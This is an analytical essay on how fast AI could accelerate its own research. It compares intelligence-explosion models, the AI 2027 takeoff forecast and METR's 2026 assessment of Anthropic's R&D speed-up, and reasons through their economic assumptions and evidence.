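In another version of the simulation, AI systems speed up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year almost doubles, to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they used because this version starts with less advanced software.

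More chips would also speed up progress. Davidson estimates that tripling compute would make it two or three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of 12. He doubts that more chips would take progress much further, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

### Estimating the limits of software

Hardware limits how far software can improve. No program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist, for example. Nobody has a theory of where the limit is, but Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two stages, using human learning as a halfway point.

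The first stage compares the compute used to train an AI system with the compute a person uses to learn over a lifetime. By one estimate, a person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that a developer will use 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. If that system is about as capable as a human expert, then people learn with about 10,000 times less compute. Allowing for errors in both numbers, they estimate that the gap is between 100-fold and a millionfold.

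The second stage estimates how much better a learning system could be than a brain. Much of the estimated gain comes from how little data brains learn from for their size. The Chinchilla results suggest training a language model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If brains followed the same rule as language models, a smaller network trained on much more data could match a brain while using about 30,000 times less compute. Brains may follow a different rule, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of 10-fold to 100,000-fold.

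The estimate also includes smaller gains from other sources. Training only on relevant material might give a 3- to 10-fold gain, better training material 3- to 300-fold, and a better learning algorithm 3- to 30-fold. All the gains beyond the level of the human brain come to 4 to 10 factors of ten. Adding the 2 to 6 from the first stage gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

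The human comparison shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but not that AI researchers could find such a method or run it on the chips they have. The figure of 10²⁴ operations also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before the lifetime of learning began.

The estimates for learning beyond the human level are weaker still. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a reader asked why better data could not help by a factor of 3,000 or 3 million. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people with relevant expertise and asked them to guess. He called his estimate for a better learning algorithm "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation. Another reader found that the upper guesses multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, although the paper had given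 12 before reducing the total to ten to avoid double counting.

Davidson then ran the simulation again, raising the upper bound on gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months went from almost zero to about 10%. Even a very poor estimate of the limit therefore makes little difference to a forecast of a few years' progress, but it can make a forecast of a decade's progress unreliable.

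Physics does not narrow the range much. Davidson estimated that computers could become about a million times as energy-efficient as the brain before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. But that limit applies to the energy used per operation, and better software reduces the number of operations.

A shortage of data could stop progress well before any of these limits. Developers made some of their past gains by training on text that already existed on the internet, and automated researchers can't find another body of existing text that large. Davidson acknowledged that one of the model's biggest weaknesses is that it doesn't reflect careful thought about data. He expects AI systems to build their own training tasks, which might teach useful skills better than web pages do, but the simulation doesn't represent this.

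### Would it end after a tenfold gain?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett expect a much smaller effect. If σ is 0.7, a value they borrow from manufacturing, the acceleration would end before reaching a tenfold gain, which is about one year of recent AI progress.

They don't show the calculation, but the production function used earlier for experiments gives a similar answer. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight and better software increases only labour. At first, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research input by 0.5%. After a tenfold gain, another 1% raises it by only 0.27%, because compute has become the scarcer input. Progress accelerates only while this percentage is above 1 when multiplied by r (here the return to both inputs together). If r is 3, the acceleration ends after a fivefold gain. It would last through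 a tenfold gain only if r were at least 3.7.

Davidson and Houlden get a much larger explosion partly because they set σ to 1, which removes the ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. Neither value comes from measurements of AI research, and Erdil and Barnett admit their evidence is too weak to rule out a σ of 1 or more.

Those who expect the tasks left to people to limit progress cite the history of automation in science. Software libraries and, more recently, language models have automated much of the programming in research, and other equipment has saved physical labour, without dramatically accelerating progress. This history fits their view, but it is weak evidence about full automation, which by definition leaves no tasks for people.

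Software progress could still make a large jump even if the acceleration ended early. With Erdil and Barnett's pessimistic σ of 0.7 and equal weights, 900 times as much labour would raise research input about 4.5-fold. If software progress sped up by the same factor for a year, it would deliver a little over two years of overall progress at the recent rate. Duplicated work would make the jump smaller, and progress would begin to slow immediately. The burst could still be noticeable, but it would not sustain itself at this value of σ.

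### The AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a faster forecast. Its median estimate for the time from a "superhuman coder" to artificial superintelligence, without any increase in training compute, is about a year. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027.

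They divided the path into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. The speed-up grows during each step.

| Step | Time for human researchers alone (median and 80% interval) | Speed-up from AI | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of no time; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5× to 25× | 4 months |
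| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25× to 250× | 4 months |
| To artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250× to 2,000× | 2 months |

A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher but is much faster and can run in many copies. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and median researchers at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best people in every kind of mental work.

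The 19-year estimate in the second row is sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI system as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to match the best, so cumulative research grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19. If going from the median to the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19. The five-year assumption implies an r of about 4 and the ten-year assumption an r of about 2.3, both well above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2.

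The speed-ups also depend heavily on judgement. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied together the gains from the separate ways such a system could help. They got a 417-fold speed-up, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26-fold and 24-fold, so they settled on 25-fold. The agreement between those two methods is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both used the same survey of eight acquaintances at AI companies, and the second also used the five-person survey behind Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up.

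By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, AI 2027's median forecast amounts to ten years of AI progress in 13 months, and about 20% of their simulations are faster. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team saw the scenario's timing as close to the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

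In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the method behind its AI 2027 scenario with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It estimates whether improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of the research speed-up take less time than the last. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't sustain an acceleration. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they get faster at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

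Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste. The group based it on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, instead of on a guess about how long people would need. This is an improvement, although skill at other tasks may be a poor guide to research taste. The new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median, but it includes growth in the supply of compute, so not all of that speed comes from software.

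AI Futures Project also criticises Davidson and Houlden for converting every improvement into a number of parallel workers. Davidson admits that his model unrealistically assumes that extra workers can stand in for better ones and that adding workers never stops helping. He hopes that these errors roughly cancel. A model based on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, avoids the conversion but needs an estimate of how much of that skill AI systems have. Kokotajlo expected disagreements about how to build such models to affect forecasts of takeoff speeds more than new evidence about their inputs would.

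### The delay from training new models

Forethought proposes reducing the delay from long training runs by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. Davidson and Houlden estimated the effect of this trade-off by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles.

They estimate that when progress accelerates, software typically has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Under the new rule, it has to double six times, and one of those doublings goes entirely into shorter training runs. The acceleration is more gradual, but the results hardly change. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year goes from 56% to 57%, and the chance of at least ten goes from 17% to 19%. The chances don't fall, because when progress slows, the company can train for longer again, which improves its models and softens the slowdown.

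This version leaves out the delay from the initial jump because Davidson and Houlden believe their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. By their rule, an eightfold jump would require cutting a three-month run to about 11 days, which would use up an eightfold gain in training efficiency. That gain would take 18 months at the recent rate of one doubling every six months, or a little over two months at eight times that rate. A company could avoid the wait if it had already shortened its runs, or if it could keep improving an existing model through post-training. Otherwise, a delay of two months or more would greatly affect a four-month forecast but matter much less for a one-year forecast.

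## What did AI companies' own acceleration show in 2026?

Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025. METR estimated this after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and thinks AI caused most of the speed-up. This is good evidence that AI can add enough research effort to speed up progress noticeably. It does not yet show that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips, and the best released models from the industry as a whole improved at close to their old rate.

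### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

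The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of that result comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models.

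The estimate also depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

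METR judges, partly from private data, that progress was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the project's staff agreed. They had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and because progress had depended on growing compute. Their change of mind is some evidence that the private data were persuasive.

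Outsiders cannot check those data, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

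The study is also limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that "messy" tasks may not have improved as quickly. Epoch AI found a similarly uneven pattern in an earlier acceleration, which appeared in three of the four measures of capability it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

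The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline, and METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than the measured one, for example, the speed-up would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. The speed-up could also be larger than estimated, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

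### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would now be about 1.2 times the original pace. Most of this help still comes from people using AI as an assistant. McCandlish says AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the speed-up. Anthropic did use more compute, but compute was already growing during the baseline period, so it could explain a faster pace only by growing faster than before. Earlier in the year, it was reasonable to suspect that the speed-up came from a one-time jump in model size. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five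 times larger. A jump in size would bring later progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also warned that the jump might be temporary. If it had been, adding the models trained after Mythos should have lowered the estimated speed-up, but the estimate rose.

Other causes are harder to exclude. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But it seems a breakthrough may be able to sustain an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and the faster growth continued for at least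 a year and a half. AI assistance can hardly have caused it, because METR's trial found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down.

A new way of training models can nearly double the pace of progress and sustain that pace for a long time. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's speedup in late 2025, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup since then to AI are mostly redacted. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused 80% of the speedup.

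### Anthropic's account of its own pace

One of Anthropic's safety commitments depends on the answer to this question. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy when overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and automation is a plausible cause.

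In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version of the same report, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

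By early November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. They disagree mainly about which baseline to use and how sure one has to be, and less about the size of the speed-up. It would be unwise to rely heavily on Anthropic's wording in either direction, because the company has a reason to present its progress as fast while it prepares to sell shares, but also a reason to stay below a factor of two, which would trigger some of its safety commitments.

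McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a company analysis within weeks. Later that month, OpenAI showed how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and proposed that all developers use this measure to monitor the pace of progress, Zvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity, like loss, measures how badly a model predicts text. Tracking it doesn't rely on staff opinions, but it misses gains from post-training, and without matching compute figures it can't show whether improvements came from better software or larger training runs.

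### A steady trend in released models

In September, before METR's study appeared, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues gives a similar gap. Their 15% threshold is roughly four to eight times the 2–4% per index point that METR's survey of technical workers implies.

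The public record was consistent with a weak feedback loop. Epoch AI estimates that the best score among released models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 17 points, or 16 a year, which is a little faster than the trend but far from double.

Both records can be right. Epoch AI's trend follows whichever developer has the best released model, while METR followed one company. A company that starts behind its rivals and catches up will have a steeper trend than the industry's best models, even if nobody's research has become more productive. METR could also include unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one can argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and the rate was otherwise unchanged, but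 he thinks the internal models rule that out.

An argument like Naam's needs estimates of how strong the feedback is now and how strong it has to be. METR's study affects only the first, because the second depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI has supplied most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, the feedback there is stronger than surveys from earlier in the year implied, and released models don't fully reflect it. The study can't show that other developers have sped up as much. If they have, their unreleased models should lift Epoch AI's trend within the next year.

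### Why measures of research input mislead

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was half that. METR calls the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

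METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own past research on how badly people answer such questions. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold productivity gain is very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

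Randomised trials would be better than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR's newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up. However, METR (2026) explains in its February progress report that some developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks, so the measured gain was probably smaller than the real one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware lists two other measures. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much each new model can speed up some training code, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April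 2026. Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, and nobody has audited them.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes that under standard economic models, eight times as much code means coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). In a Cobb–Douglas function, for example, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 2.8 if code has a weight of one-half, and by 2 if it has a weight of one-third. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. AI systems often write longer code than people do, which could account for some of the eightfold increase.

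In September Anthropic published an automation index that rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from these ratings is risky because people usually hand over the easiest work first. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done.

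Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in ordinary software development. AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%. A release requires planning, testing and decisions as well as code, and a research result requires at least as much work beyond coding.

To illustrate how much additional research input may have sped up progress at Anthropic, suppose the pace of progress is proportional to research input raised to some power. If staff really were 12 times as productive and progress doubled, the exponent would be ln 2 / ln 12, or about 0.28. If they were only three times as productive and progress still doubled, it would be about 0.63.

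The calculation changes again for software alone. Tadepalli estimated that software contributed about 46% of recent progress and compute 54%. If overall progress doubled while the contribution of compute stayed the same, software progress must have sped up by a factor of (2 − 0.54)/0.46, or about 3.2. The table uses a rounded factor of three.

| Assumed rise in research input | Exponent if overall progress doubled | Exponent if software progress tripled |
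|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 4× (the Mythos Preview survey) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 8× (lines of code) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 12× (the Slack polls) | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The same speed-up is compatible with severe duplication of work or with none, depending on which input measure is right. A low exponent would also be unsurprising if AI increased only labour. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, a twelvefold increase in labour raises total research input 2.3-fold, which is close to the doubling METR found. The polls could therefore be accurate without contradicting METR's estimate, although that is no reason to believe them.

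### What a doubled pace implies about returns

None of these exponents is r, because they leave out how quickly improvements get harder to find. Learning about r requires watching what happens after the pace has risen.

In the Jones model, the effect of a single jump in research effort fades, so a lasting increase in the pace requires effort to grow faster too. The next table shows how much faster, using Tadepalli's central values. It assumes that Anthropic's human research effort kept growing at the rate needed to sustain the old pace, and that AI supplied the rest of the effort.

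| Sustained pace of software progress | Growth in research effort needed per year | Growth AI would have to supply | AI's share of the growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2.4× | none | 0% |
| Twice as fast | 5.6× | 2.4× | 50% |
| Three times as fast | 13× | 5.6× | 67% |

These calculations are also illustrative, but the last column is more reliable than the rest because it doesn't depend on r or the duplication penalty. A software singularity would require AI to supply all the growth in effort. If Anthropic's pace has been steady at its new level, the feedback is about half to two-thirds as strong as it would need to be, which is much closer to the threshold than a 5- to 10-fold shortfall.

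It is still below the threshold, because if progress is only steady while the human effort behind it keeps growing, progress would slow once that growth stopped. With self-sustaining acceleration, the line on the index would keep getting steeper, even after allowing for new staff and chips.

METR's published result can't distinguish these cases well, because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after. The estimate would be much the same whether the pace had jumped and stayed level or was still climbing. Some growth rates appear to have risen again, which favours a continuing climb. But a new training method may have caused much of the original jump. AI would then have supplied less of the effort than the table assumes, which would count against a continuing climb.

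If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make two more years' worth of progress by October 2027 and another two by October 2028. If instead every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next two years' worth takes 12 months, the two after that take six, the next two take three, and in the model progress becomes infinite within two years. Cotra describes a naive extrapolation of this compounding kind, which implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration continues to compound. One year of data from one company is not enough to establish that it will.

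METR looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is still relevant to the dispute about experiments. If AI labour tripled the pace of software progress, and experiment compute grew no faster than before, the elasticity of substitution σ would have to be above about 0.6 with equal weights on labour and compute, and above about 0.7 with two-thirds of the weight on compute.

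That would rule out the most pessimistic estimates of σ but leave open the whole range between 0.7 and 1, where experiments eventually limit progress. It also depends on a figure that only Anthropic and METR have seen. If the company moved chips from other uses to experiments during the year, its researchers had more of both inputs, and the speed-up is much weaker evidence of how well one input can replace the other.
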